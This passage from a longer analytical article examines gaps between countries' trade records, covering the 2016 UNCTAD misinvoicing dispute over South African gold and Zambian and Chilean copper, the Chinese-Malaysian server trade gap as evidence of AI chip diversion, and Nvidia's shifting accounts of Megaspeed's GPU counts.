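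Even proof that someone lied about a shipment of computer goods would not show that it contained AI chips. Five days after the June seizure, officers at the same airport found 4,760 cartridges of methamphetamine-laced vape liquid hidden inside computer casings.

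## Gold and copper exports wrongly reported as missing in 2016

None of the chip cases so far has a complete public explanation, but an older dispute about gold and copper came much closer to one. In July 2016 a study for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, compared five countries' export records with their customers' import records and reported tens of billions of dollars' worth of goods missing. It concluded that almost all of South Africa's gold was leaving the country unreported. About three quarters of the supposedly missing gold was in South Africa's own public statistics, which the study had not checked.

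### The method

The study looked for misinvoicing, which means giving customs a false value for a shipment or not declaring it at all. An exporter might understate a shipment to keep foreign currency abroad, or overstate it to collect an export incentive. Ndikumana (2016), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries*, used this formula:

misinvoicing = imports recorded by the partner − 1.1 × exports recorded by the exporter

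The factor of 1.1 adds 10% for freight and insurance. A positive result counts as underinvoicing by the exporter and a negative one as overinvoicing. But the formula measures only the mirror gap, so it also counts legitimate differences between the two records as misinvoicing.

Ndikumana argued that statistical errors could not have caused the gaps, because errors would average out to zero over time, while the gaps lasted for years and sometimes grew. Random errors do average out, but a difference between two countries' recording rules skews the figures in the same direction every year, and the resulting gap grows as trade grows.

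### Gold under another heading

In the UN's Comtrade database, South Africa's gold exports from 2000 to 2014 total $34.5 billion, while its trading partners' gold imports from South Africa total $116.2 billion (all amounts in this dispute are in 2014 dollars). The formula gives $78.2 billion of underinvoicing, or 67% of the partners' figure. Ndikumana called this "pure smuggling".

Most of the gap came from a difference in classification. Until 2011, South Africa listed most of its gold exports as monetary gold because its reporting rules treated gold as money regardless of the buyer's purpose. Importing countries listed the same gold as non-monetary. Comtrade has no figures for South Africa's monetary gold exports, and the study compared only non-monetary gold. For 2010, it compared $247 million of exports with $6.5 billion of imports, while South Africa's central bank recorded $8.7 billion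 of gold exports that year.

South Africa also did not report where its gold went. In 2011 it moved all its gold exports to the non-monetary heading, which made the Comtrade total more realistic, but most of the exports still had no recorded destination. South Africa's figures therefore still did not match those of individual importing countries. India recorded $40.2 billion of gold imports from South Africa over the whole period, while South Africa recorded $202 million of gold exports to India.

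The South African Chamber of Mines hired the consultancy Eunomix to check the study. *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (2017) compares three other South African sources: the central bank's export figures and two sets of production figures. Their totals for 2000 to 2014 are all between $95 billion and $98 billion. Their average is $19.5 billion below the partners' imports, a quarter of the original gap. The mining industry paid for this work, but the central bank's figures are public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

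Eunomix then applied the study's own 10% allowance, which reduced the gap to $9.8 billion. But gold is so valuable for its weight that freight and insurance are unlikely to cost close to 10%, so $19.5 billion is the fairer figure.

All of the remaining gap dates from after 2010. The South African average is $4.5 billion higher than the partners' figure for 2000–2010 and $24.0 billion lower for 2011–2014. Eunomix thinks the likely cause is gold from countries such as Ghana and Mali that is refined in South Africa. South Africa leaves this gold out of its export figures, but importers list it as South African. Such gold made up about half of what South Africa was refining when the review appeared. If the share was the same in 2011–2014, foreign gold was worth about as much as South Africa's own output of $33 billion, which is more than enough to fill the gap. Yearly refinery figures would make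 this explanation more convincing, since it has to account for why the gap opened only in 2011. An earlier version of the review, Eunomix's *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing* (2016), did not rule out some misinvoicing.

### Copper that went somewhere else

Zambia recorded $28.9 billion of copper exports to Switzerland between 1995 and 2014, just over half of its total, but Switzerland recorded no copper imports from Zambia. Swiss companies such as Glencore buy the copper and have it shipped straight to customers in other countries, a practice economists call merchanting. Nvidia's Singapore revenue involved a similar difference between where the buyer was and where the goods went, although Nvidia took the country from invoices and Zambia took it from customs declarations.

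Suppose a Swiss trader buys $100 million of Zambian copper and delivers it to Germany. Freight and insurance add 10%. Zambia records the export as going to Switzerland, and Germany records an import from Zambia. The formula gives minus $110 million for Switzerland and plus $110 million for Germany, which cancel out, as they should for a legitimate sale.

The real figures only partly cancel. The study's results imply that all countries together recorded about $44.7 billion of copper imports from Zambia. That is $17.2 billion more than Zambia said it had sent to places other than Switzerland, so about 60% of the "Swiss" copper appears in other countries' records, while the other $11.7 billion is missing from them. Some of the missing copper may have been in warehouses, or importers may have listed it under another country of origin, but exporters may also have overstated some shipments. Merchanting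 explains why Switzerland recorded no copper, but it does not rule out misreporting by some Zambian exporters.

For Chile, the formula showed $16.1 billion of copper missing from Dutch records. The Netherlands has the port of Rotterdam and many bonded warehouses, where goods can wait without legally entering the country. An exporter may name the Netherlands because the ship is going there or because the buyer has an office there, even if the copper ends up elsewhere. Germany recorded $9.4 billion more Chilean copper than the formula allowed for, so much of the "Dutch" copper may have gone there. Confirming this would require shipping records.

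Wrongly recorded destinations cannot explain Chile's total, because copper that lands in Germany still counts as an import from Chile. Chile's exports to the world as a whole appeared overinvoiced by $44.4 billion. Forstater (2017), in *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering*, points to the freight allowance. Copper sells for about $5,000 a tonne and costs tens of dollars a tonne to ship, or roughly 1% of its price. A correctly invoiced $100 million shipment would arrive with a value of $101 million, but the formula would expect $110 million and count it as $9 million short. About $490 billion of correctly invoiced exports would produce Chile's entire gap. Over the 25 years of the study, that is about $20 billion a year, which is plausible for the world's largest copper producer.

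### How far the claim and the correction spread

UNCTAD (2016) announced on 16 July that some countries were losing "as much as 67% of their exports" to misinvoicing. The 67% matches the result for South African gold alone, but the wording suggested a share of a country's total exports. The Financial Times ran the story, and the Chilean newspaper Diario Financiero reprinted it. The reprint, *Misinvoicing of commodities costs billions to developing world*, said that experts believe most misinvoicing is illegal. Two days after the announcement, the trade press was repeating the figure, for example in Kilian's (2016) *Misinvoicing causing countries to lose up to 67% export earnings*.

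Forstater published a first rebuttal of the study on 20 July. On 28 July the head of Statistics South Africa, Pali Lehohla, disputed its accuracy (Peyper, 2016, *StatsSA boss slams UN invoice-fraud report*) and called its release "irresponsible", according to Engineering News' *Stats SA boss slams UN invoice-fraud report*. Some outlets that had reported the findings also covered the dispute, including the trade finance magazine GTR in *Tempers flare over UN misinvoicing study*. According to Eunomix, UNCTAD replied in August that it used the word misinvoicing "in its most technical sense" and was not accusing anyone, though this is hard to reconcile with the phrase "pure smuggling".

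UNCTAD published the revised study, *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries*, on 23 December 2016. It dropped the smuggling accusation and described the gaps as a "prima facie indication" of misinvoicing, but most of the estimates stayed the same.

| Exports | July 2016 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| South African gold | $78.2 billion underinvoiced | $57.1 billion underinvoiced (to 2010 only) |
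| Zambian copper | $17.3 billion overinvoiced | $14.5 billion underinvoiced |
| Chilean copper | $44.4 billion overinvoiced | unchanged |
| South African silver and platinum | $24.0 billion underinvoiced | unchanged |

The new gold estimate still left out monetary gold. Forstater reports that Ndikumana said adding monetary and non-monetary gold together would be comparing "apples and oranges". But Eunomix calculates that if the two categories covered different gold, South Africa would have exported $202 billion of gold between 2000 and 2014, more than twice what it mined.

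The revision arguably made the Zambian estimate worse, because it removed exports to Switzerland but kept the imports recorded by the countries where the copper arrived. In the example above, this removes the minus $110 million that offset the plus $110 million, so an honest sale appears as $110 million of underinvoicing. Forstater also notes that Comtrade had no South African platinum exports for 2000 and 2002, though the country's tax authority had recorded normal amounts. The revision still counted those two years as underinvoicing. Using data from South Africa's trade department, Eunomix gets $15 billion for silver and platinum instead of $24 billion.

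UNCTAD continued to defend its method and argued that the gaps were a problem whatever their cause. If copper only passes through a country, the exporter should not list that country as the destination. A producing country that does not know where its copper goes also cannot tell whether it is getting a fair price. These are good reasons for better records, but they are not evidence of fraud.

UNCTAD also had reason to complain about South Africa's data. UNCTAD says the trade department raised its total for gold exports from about $34 billion to about $62 billion in September 2016, after the first version of the study. The department's figures for 2009 and 2010 are still about twice the central bank's.

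In February 2017 UNCTAD's secretary-general, Mukhisa Kituyi, said it had been a mistake to "blankly generalise" that the differences were misinvoicing, according to a Fin24 article quoted by Eunomix. UNCTAD did not withdraw the study, and six months later the mining industry was still asking it to, in the Chamber of Mines' *UNCTAD should withdraw fatally flawed report* (2017). Global Financial Integrity, a Washington group that uses a similar method, did stop comparing Zambian copper and South African gold partner by partner, according to the Center for Global Development. But Östensson (2024) was still rebutting UNCTAD's claims that misinvoiced South African gold accounted for huge illicit flows.

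### Usual causes of mirror gaps

The dispute involved most of the ordinary reasons two countries' trade records disagree. The sizes below are examples, and they can differ a lot for other goods and countries.

| Cause | Usual direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Imports higher | 5% (Mexico) to 16% (Peru); about 1% for copper |
| Origin against consignment | Exports higher for the hub, imports higher for the final destination | Ivorian cocoa: $5.0 billion for the Netherlands, $4.6 billion for Germany |
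| Transit and free zones | Exports higher while goods wait | No general estimate |
| Merchanting | Exports higher for the trader's country | Up to 100%, as with Zambia and Switzerland |
| Withheld data | Higher on the side that publishes | Over 99% for South African gold sent to India |
| Shipments that cross a year-end | Exports higher when trade is growing | About 4% in the example below |

**Freight and insurance.** UNCTAD defends its 10% allowance by citing country averages, and South Africa's average of 11% is close to it. But these costs vary widely between products. Forstater cites iron ore that sold for $60 a tonne at a Chinese port, of which $9 was freight. That is about 18% of the $51 export price, so under the formula the honest sale would appear 8% underinvoiced.

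Warehouses in Amsterdam clean, blend and store cocoa beans before delivering them to chocolate makers elsewhere in Europe. This may explain the two gaps in the table. Beans still in a bonded warehouse may not yet appear in any country's imports, so when stocks build up, the world's recorded exports can exceed its recorded imports.

Governments sometimes leave a product or partner country out of their trade data to keep a company's business confidential. When the exporting country omits the destination, as South Africa did with gold, importing countries report goods that the exporter doesn't seem to have sent them. If the importing country withholds the data instead, the goods seem to go missing in transit.

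**Reporting lags.** UNCTAD argues that lags hardly matter in annual figures, because late arrivals from last year roughly offset goods that arrive too late for this year's total. This works for steady trade. If exports instead double in January from $10 million to $20 million a month, and each shipment takes a month to arrive, the year's exports are $240 million and its imports are $230 million, a gap of about 4%. But in January alone, half of the exports seem to be missing. Lags can therefore distort monthly figures for AI servers much more than annual figures for gold.

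Adding up a country's trade with all its partners is a useful first test, because errors in the recorded destination cancel out in the total. Gaps caused by freight, different product headings, unpublished data or smuggling remain. The test does not work with only Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade, because a server missing from one country's records may be in a third country's.

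## The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* by Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI. The $3.2 billion gap is better evidence of diversion than Nvidia's Singapore revenue or Malaysia's import surge, because it concerns shipments from Malaysia to China. Freight, prices and shipping dates explain little of the gap. Several other innocent explanations could account for much more of it, and the two totals cannot rule them out.

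Juniewicz words the finding carefully, since smuggling would produce a gap like this but so would other things. About 84% of the trade is missing from Malaysia's records. That is a larger share than the 67% of South African gold that UNCTAD reported as smuggled, but most of that gold turned up under another heading. A big gap is therefore not much stronger evidence of smuggling than a small one until someone has checked the likely causes.

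Treating the whole $3.2 billion as smuggled chips also assumes that every unmatched server contained restricted chips and that no matched server did. The second assumption is as doubtful as the first, because an exporter could have declared a server honestly to Malaysian customs and still broken US rules by sending it to China.

$3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 GPUs at the $34,000 each used earlier, or 64,000 at the $50,000 each that one Chinese company agreed to pay a broker. Those quantities are between a seventh and a fifth of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling for the same two years. Taiwan sent Malaysia roughly $22 billion of computers in that time, so Malaysia had easily enough hardware to supply them.

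If 94,000 GPUs did leave for China, Malaysia's data centers needed about 170 megawatts less power than the import figures suggested. In the middle case calculated earlier, the 2025 imports would have needed 400 to 550 megawatts more than the new capacity. Smuggling on this scale would explain less than half of that shortfall, even if all of it happened in 2025.

The missing trade would be hard to notice in Malaysia's overall figures because it equals about 0.4% of the country's total exports in the two years and about 2% of its re-exports.

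### Why only one country might record the trade

China does not ban the sale of these chips, so a Chinese importer who truthfully declares a restricted server usually admits to nothing illegal under Chinese law. A false customs declaration, however, would be an offence. Some Chinese companies do seem willing to record such hardware in documents. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that Chinese financing filings show the AI company Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

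The exporter has more to lose. A company that told Dell or Super Micro it would keep the servers in Malaysia does not want a customs record showing that it sent them to Shenzhen. US officials could use the record to blacklist the company or prosecute the people behind it, and suppliers would stop selling to it.

Malaysian law gave exporters less reason to lie for most of this period. *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (The Diplomat, June 2025) reported that Malaysia did not treat Nvidia-powered servers as controlled goods under its Strategic Trade Act. Until the permit rule of 14 July 2025, an exporter who wanted to hide a sale from the Americans had to lie to Malaysia about goods it could legally export from there. Some smugglers may have thought it safer to declare their servers truthfully, in which case those servers are included in the $0.6 billion.

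The permit rule made hiding shipments more attractive, because an honest declaration now drew attention to a missing permit. China's records may have become less complete at about the same time, because the Chinese government's restrictions on H20 imports gave importers a reason to hide those chips from Chinese customs too. The gap could therefore have shrunk in late 2025 even if smuggling had not.

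### Freight, prices and dates

Adding 10% for freight and insurance to Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports accounts for $0.06 billion, or 2% of the gap. Freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to explain the whole gap.

Even a 10% allowance for shipping is far too high for AI hardware. Nvidia's server with eight H100s would cost $272,000 at $34,000 per GPU. It weighs about 130 kilograms, so flying it to China at $10 a kilogram would cost $1,300, about 0.5% of its price.

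A middleman's markup could explain more of the gap. Suppose a Malaysian company sells servers to a trader in Hong Kong, who resells them to a Chinese buyer while they are in transit. Malaysia records the first price and China records the second. If the price doubled, the $0.6 billion of recorded exports would become $1.2 billion of imports, explaining $0.6 billion of the gap. Doubling is the top of the range Epoch AI gives for resale of smuggled chips. An ordinary server dealer could hardly double its prices, so a markup this large would itself suggest restricted goods.

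Shipping dates explain very little of the gap. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would count only in China's total. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a two-week voyage would add about $80 million to that total at the start of the period and remove a similar amount at the end. For late arrivals to explain the whole gap, $3.2 billion of servers would have to have been in transit to China at the start of 2024, but Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in all of 2023 were worth only $1.3 billion.

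Freight and a doubled price together would reduce the gap to about $2.5 billion. Without the implausible markup, it stays above $3 billion.

### The country the importer names

China's published import figures normally list goods by country of origin. A server that China counts as an import from Malaysia should therefore be one that the importer declared as made in Malaysia, whatever route it took. This method can make lawful trade look like smuggling or hide actual smuggling.

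The table shows four ways for $100 million of servers to reach Shenzhen. It assumes that Malaysian exporters do not know about resale abroad.

| Route to Shenzhen | Malaysia's server exports to China | China's imports from Malaysia, by origin | China's imports from Malaysia, by consignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Johor and sent directly | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Built in Johor, then resold from a warehouse in Singapore | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
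| Built in Taiwan, imported into Malaysia, then exported under a false description | $0 | $0, or $100 million if the importer names Malaysia | $100 million |
| Built in Taiwan and redirected from a Malaysian free zone | $0 | $0, or $100 million if the importer names Malaysia | $100 million |

The best innocent explanation for the gap is that servers travel from Malaysia to China through Singapore. Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia, both truthfully, and the servers could be entirely ordinary.

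Malaysia's exports to other countries put a rough limit on how much of the gap could be goods that reached China indirectly. The balance for 2025 put Malaysia's exports of computers and parts at $7.0 billion to $9.7 billion, of which $5.8 billion went to the United States. That leaves $1.2 billion to $3.9 billion for all other countries, including China. Doubling this to cover 2024, which is generous because Johor's factories were smaller then, and subtracting the $0.6 billion declared to China leaves $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion. At least 44% of those goods would have had to end up in China to fill the gap, even though Mexico, Thailand and Europe were also buying computers. If the low estimate is right, even all of those goods would not have filled it.

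The manufacturer Wiwynn could account for some of the gap. Its Malaysian unit invoices nearly everything to Taiwan, so a careless exporter might name Taiwan as the destination of a rack bound for China. But in 2025, customers in Asia outside Taiwan accounted for only about 5% of Wiwynn's revenue, or $1.5 billion across all its factories, and most of that probably did not come from servers built in Johor for Chinese buyers. Indirect sales of Malaysian-made servers could plausibly explain hundreds of millions of dollars of the gap, but probably not most of it.

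The Taiwanese servers in the table have the opposite effect. If their Chinese importers named the true origin, China counted them as imports from Taiwan, so the $3.8 billion excludes them and diversion through Malaysia could be larger than the gap. Smuggled Taiwanese servers appear in the gap only if importers named Malaysia as the origin, perhaps because a Malaysian broker supplied the paperwork. A Chinese figure based on consignment would avoid this problem and also rule out the Singapore route as an explanation.

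Free zones could in principle explain a gap of any size, because servers waiting at Kuala Lumpur airport for an onward flight may never enter Malaysia's trade totals. Such stops can be legitimate, since companies use airports to combine cargo from several suppliers. But stopping in Kuala Lumpur takes a server going from Taiwan to Shenzhen thousands of kilometres out of its way, which makes more sense for a seller who needs to hide the destination.

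A free zone explains why Malaysia did not record the servers, but it does not make sending them to China lawful. Malaysia's permit rule also covers transit, so lawful shipments after July 2025 should have left a record at the trade ministry even if they are missing from the export statistics.

Moving $3.2 billion in goods would take about 256 shipments the size of the two that customs officers seized at the airport in 2026, or one every three days for two years. A busy cargo airport could easily handle that. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade records add up to only 0.4% of the gap, and some of those went through Vietnam or India, so they neither confirm nor contradict the larger figure.

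### Codes, ordinary servers and H20s

Malaysia may also have recorded the goods under another HS code. An honest exporter and importer could easily choose different codes for a GPU board, but they should usually agree on the code for a finished server. If different codes caused the gap, Malaysia's recorded exports of computer parts or other computer units to China should exceed China's recorded imports of them from Malaysia by about $3.2 billion.

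Malaysia's total exports to China rose by less than 1% in 2025, which gives no obvious sign of billions of dollars of extra hardware recorded under other customs headings. But a fall in other exports could have offset the increase, and Malaysia exports so many ordinary chips that servers recorded under a chip code would be hard to spot.

Finding the goods under a parts code would not prove the trade legitimate, because an honest disagreement over classification and a deliberate false declaration can produce the same trade figures. The senders of the servers seized at the airport also allegedly declared them as components.

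The servers may also have been ordinary ones, which China buys in large numbers. This is a good reason to doubt that all $3.8 billion worth of servers contained restricted chips, but it does not explain why Malaysia recorded so little of the trade. An exporter has no reason to hide an ordinary server, so even if the servers were ordinary, the gap would still need another explanation, such as resale through Singapore.

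The same is true of the H20s that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until April 2025. That trade was worth almost $18 billion. If 18% of it had come through Malaysia in finished servers, it would account for the whole gap without anyone breaking a US rule.

The amount is plausible, but the route is less so. A seller of legal H20s could send them straight from Taiwan to China and had no reason to misdescribe them. Many H20s presumably also entered China as boards for Chinese server makers to install, and these would not count as server imports. But some could have gone through a regional warehouse or a Malaysian factory, and $18 billion is so much larger than the gap that even a small share would matter.

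Price per kilogram is a good way to tell these goods apart, because an AI server is heavy but costs much more for its weight. The table assumes that an H20 server weighs the same as an H100 server and costs $130,000, since Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $12,000 per H20. It also assumes that an ordinary server weighs 30 kilograms and costs $10,000.

| Contents of the $3.2 billion | Value per kilogram | Servers | Total weight |
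|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with eight H100s | $2,100 | 11,800 | 1,500 tonnes |
| Servers with eight H20s | $1,000 | 24,600 | 3,200 tonnes |
| Ordinary servers | $330 | 320,000 | 9,600 tonnes |

An average of around $2,000 per kilogram in China's import records would practically rule out ordinary servers. A low average would be less conclusive, because cheap servers weigh much more per dollar and pull the average down. If half the value came from H100 servers and half from ordinary ones, the average would be only about $575 per kilogram, even though the shipments included $1.6 billion of restricted hardware. Separate averages for each month or Chinese province would be harder to misread.

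### What monthly figures and other countries could add

The explanations imply different timing for the shipments. H20 servers should have arrived mostly before the licence requirement of April 2025, perhaps with a rush just before it. Shipments of ordinary servers from Johor should have increased gradually as the new factories opened.

Smuggled servers probably arrived later. Epoch AI's model assigns 18% of 2024's smuggling to the first quarter and 33% to the last. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled between April and July, and the alleged $510 million Super Micro diversion falls in April and May. A jump in China's imports from Malaysia in May or June 2025, at about $2,000 per kilogram, would be very hard to explain with legal trade. A jump in March could be a last rush for H20s or early deliveries of restricted servers.

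Malaysia's declared exports to China and Hong Kong barely changed in April 2025. If Chinese customs recorded a surge of servers from Malaysia in April or early May, Malaysian exporters probably did not declare most of the increase as exports to either destination.

Comparisons with other countries would help show whether such gaps are normal. Mexico is a useful control because it builds many servers, mainly for the United States, and is not a well-known route for smuggling to China. If China also recorded six times as many servers arriving from Mexico as Mexico recorded sending, the likely cause would be a difference in recording rules. If the two countries' records closely matched, the gap with Malaysia would look more unusual.

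Comparing Chinese and Thai records would test whether smuggling shows up in these figures at all. In the Super Micro case, the Bangkok company OBON reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion of servers, which Grunewald says would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a country with only a few hundred. If many of those servers went on to China and their importers named Thailand as the source, China's recorded imports from Thailand should be far higher than Thailand's recorded exports to China. If there is no such gap, either the servers did not reach China or the importers named another country. The second possibility would make a gap with Malaysia harder to interpret.

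Comparing China's records with Taiwan's could fill in that missing part. Servers built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia or Thailand may appear in China's records as Taiwanese, while Taiwan recorded them as exports to Malaysia or Thailand. Lawful resale through Hong Kong would create the same kind of gap, so a gap with Taiwan would not prove smuggling either. A gap with Singapore would be similarly hard to interpret because so much lawful trade passes through it. Vietnam builds electronics and also appears in the shipments C4ADS considers suspicious, so a gap there could come from both lawful trade and smuggling.

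### Reactions and the evidence that could settle it

Malaysian officials have responded to allegations about re-exports, but not specifically to the $3.2 billion. Caixin's *马来西亚拟立法加强数据中心监管 防止先进AI芯片转出口* (2026) reported on 13 November 2026 that Malaysia planned a law to tighten supervision of data centers and stop re-exports of advanced AI chips. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that the government was also working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Bankers told Teoh's newspaper that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled.

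Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued rules requiring licences for semiconductor shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*). Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the rules and said it would notify the 117 data center projects it had approved (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

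On 19 November, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of whether chips brought into or routed through Malaysia had been re-exported, and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). The review covers routed chips, so it could find shipments that never entered the export totals. But because it checks compliance with Malaysian law, a truthfully declared shipment to China in early 2025 could pass even if it was diversion under US rules.

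Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. That was seven months before the end of the period Juniewicz studied, so his statement cannot be used to rebut her finding. Nvidia has since made more specific claims about the chips of one customer, Megaspeed, but a count of one company's hardware would not explain a gap between two countries' records.

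The two totals are evidence of large-scale diversion through Malaysia. The gap runs in the direction smuggling would produce, the importer had less reason to lie than the exporter, and the explanations that are easiest to calculate account for far too little of it. Prosecutors and journalists have also described individual schemes worth billions of dollars, so smuggling on this scale is plausible. Restricted chips probably make up a substantial part of the gap. The totals do not justify treating all $3.2 billion as smuggled, because resale through other countries, different codes and legal H20s could each account for a large part of it.

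More detailed statistics could narrow down the explanations for the gap with fairly little effort. Chinese and Malaysian figures by month, full product code and weight would show whether the missing goods were expensive enough for their weight to be AI servers, and whether they were recorded under another heading. Import figures by both country of origin and country of consignment would show how many of the goods were shipped from Malaysia and how many were made there but shipped from elsewhere.

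Individual shipping records would show what explains the gap. Investigators could take the air waybill number from a Chinese import declaration, find the same flight in Malaysian records, and read what the exporter had declared. A truthful declaration of an export to a Singapore warehouse would point to ordinary resale. A transit form would point to a free zone. A declaration of "computer components" for a cargo of finished servers would point to concealment. The servers' serial numbers would then show which chips they contained and which customer had promised to keep them.

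Chinese customs has little reason to help enforce US export controls. Malaysia can start with its own records, by checking cargo manifests for flights to China against export declarations and permits. It can also ask Dell, Super Micro and Nvidia to trace any serial numbers it finds.

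## Megaspeed: chips imported and chips counted

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 could reflect smuggling or have an innocent explanation, as could the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. The Megaspeed gap should be easier to resolve because it concerns one owner's machines, each with a serial number. US prosecutors linked Megaspeed to diversion in charges unsealed in December 2026, but the servers they describe may not be part of the missing hardware.

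### The figures

Bloomberg published the two main numbers in December 2025. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's description of the import period, from Megaspeed's "founding in 2023 through November of this year". Bloomberg has since added two more figures, which Stanciuc repeats in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported, 2023 to November 2025 | Trade records |
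| At least 136,000 GPUs | GPUs in that hardware | Trade records |
| About 86,000 GPUs | Servers and racks owned by Megaspeed | Nvidia's site visits |
| At least 17,544 GPUs, about $787 million | GB300s imported in November 2025 | Malaysian trade records |
| 50,000 GPUs | Shortfall in the sales count Nvidia gave US officials | Bloomberg's comparison |

C4ADS says the $4.6 billion of imports began in 2022, but it credits the figure to Bloomberg and the New York Times, so this is not a separate count. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed emerged only in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created a unit in Singapore. The later start date is therefore almost certainly right. The choice of date doesn't change the gap, since the total is the same.

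The last row of the table covers how many chips Nvidia believed its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, whereas the gap is between the chips imported and those Nvidia found on its site visits. The two shortfalls may have the same cause. If Nvidia's list was missing 50,000 chips, its inspectors could have found every chip on the list and still counted 50,000 fewer than were imported.

That could easily happen, because Nvidia has to rely on server makers to know what Megaspeed bought.

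### Ordinary explanations

Recent arrivals could explain some of the gap. Nvidia reported the results of its checks in mid-November 2025, so its inspectors probably missed most of the GB300s that arrived that month. If Bloomberg's total includes all 17,544 of them, about 32,500 GPUs are left to explain. Goods still on their way to Malaysia cannot explain the rest, because they would not yet be in Malaysia's import records.

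The missing chips could have been in storage. Most of them seem to be Nvidia Blackwells. At the 2.3 kilowatts per B200 used earlier, 50,000 B200s would need 115 megawatts, a quarter to a third of the data center capacity Malaysia added in 2025. Megaspeed may well have had to wait for that much power. With eight GPUs per server, the chips would fill 6,250 servers, which would fit in a warehouse smaller than a football pitch if each boxed server took up a square metre of floor.

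Long storage would have been expensive, though. At $34,000 each, 50,000 GPUs are worth $1.7 billion, and if they lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them in boxes costs about $28 million a month. A delay of a few months is believable for a company whose data halls are late, but a year would be odd.

In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. If it found around 50,000, the gap was a false positive.

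Sites that Nvidia had not visited could have held more hardware, which would narrow the gap. But Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, and Stanciuc reports that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. They may have known the tenant by a subsidiary's name, or the machines may have been moved before Bloomberg asked. If Nvidia instead counted servers that were never at those two sites, the true gap is larger than 50,000.

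Megaspeed could also have sold some of the machines. WireScreen notes that dealers can legally resell advanced chips to countries that are not under an export ban. Bloomberg's figure of 86,000 covers hardware that Megaspeed owned, so it might exclude servers that the company imported and then transferred to an affiliate or a leasing company. This would be a good explanation for a few thousand GPUs. But a lawful sale of $1.7 billion of servers would have left invoices and a buyer who could confirm it, and Megaspeed would have had strong reason to provide that evidence.

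Counting mistakes could also explain the gap, because both totals convert servers and racks into GPUs. A Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon, and someone working from trade records might count each as a GPU. Double-counting 50,000 GPUs in this way would turn a true total of 86,000 into 136,000, accounting for the entire difference.

The prices make such a large mistake unlikely. If $4.6 billion had bought only 86,000 GPUs, they would have cost an average of $53,500 each, including each GPU's share of the server cost. The GB300s that arrived in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each, and much of Megaspeed's earlier hardware was presumably cheaper. A smaller conversion error is still possible.

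Late arrivals and storage are the best innocent explanations for the gap, and together they could account for all of it. The evidence that they did comes mainly from Nvidia.

### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia has given several accounts of its dealings with Megaspeed:

| Date | Nvidia's statement |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Megaspeed has no ties to China |
| Mid-November 2025 | Checks found everything where it should be, and the US government had said there was no need to cut Megaspeed off |
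| December 2025 | Additional warehouses held the missing hardware |
| About August 2026 | Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang |
| November 2026 | Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 |
| 3 December 2026 | Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in July 2025 because it would not open some boxes |

Alice Huang is a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the August statement in a call with a White House official, according to a person familiar with the call.

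Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because the company was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Two days earlier, he had told congressional investigators that he did not recall or know why the sales stopped or how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He told the Senate committee that he had learned the reason only that week.

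The refusal makes storage a less convincing explanation. A company waiting for power would have boxes in a warehouse, but it would normally be glad to open them. If the refusal led to the mid-2025 ban, it came months before Nvidia said that everything was where it should be. Nvidia may have inspected the boxes in the meantime, but it has not said so.

Some of the other statements can be reconciled. Nvidia could have asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off, been told it did not, and cut it off anyway. The GB300s still arrived five months after the ban. Commerce has allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed spare parts since the ban, but 17,544 GPUs are far too many to be spares. A server maker may have delivered an order it had accepted earlier, or Megaspeed may have bought from another reseller.

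Nvidia also had a stake in the result. Megaspeed was one of its largest customers in the region, and a finding of diversion would have embarrassed Nvidia. This does not show that the count was wrong, but it is a good reason to want one from somebody else.

### Chinese owners and customers

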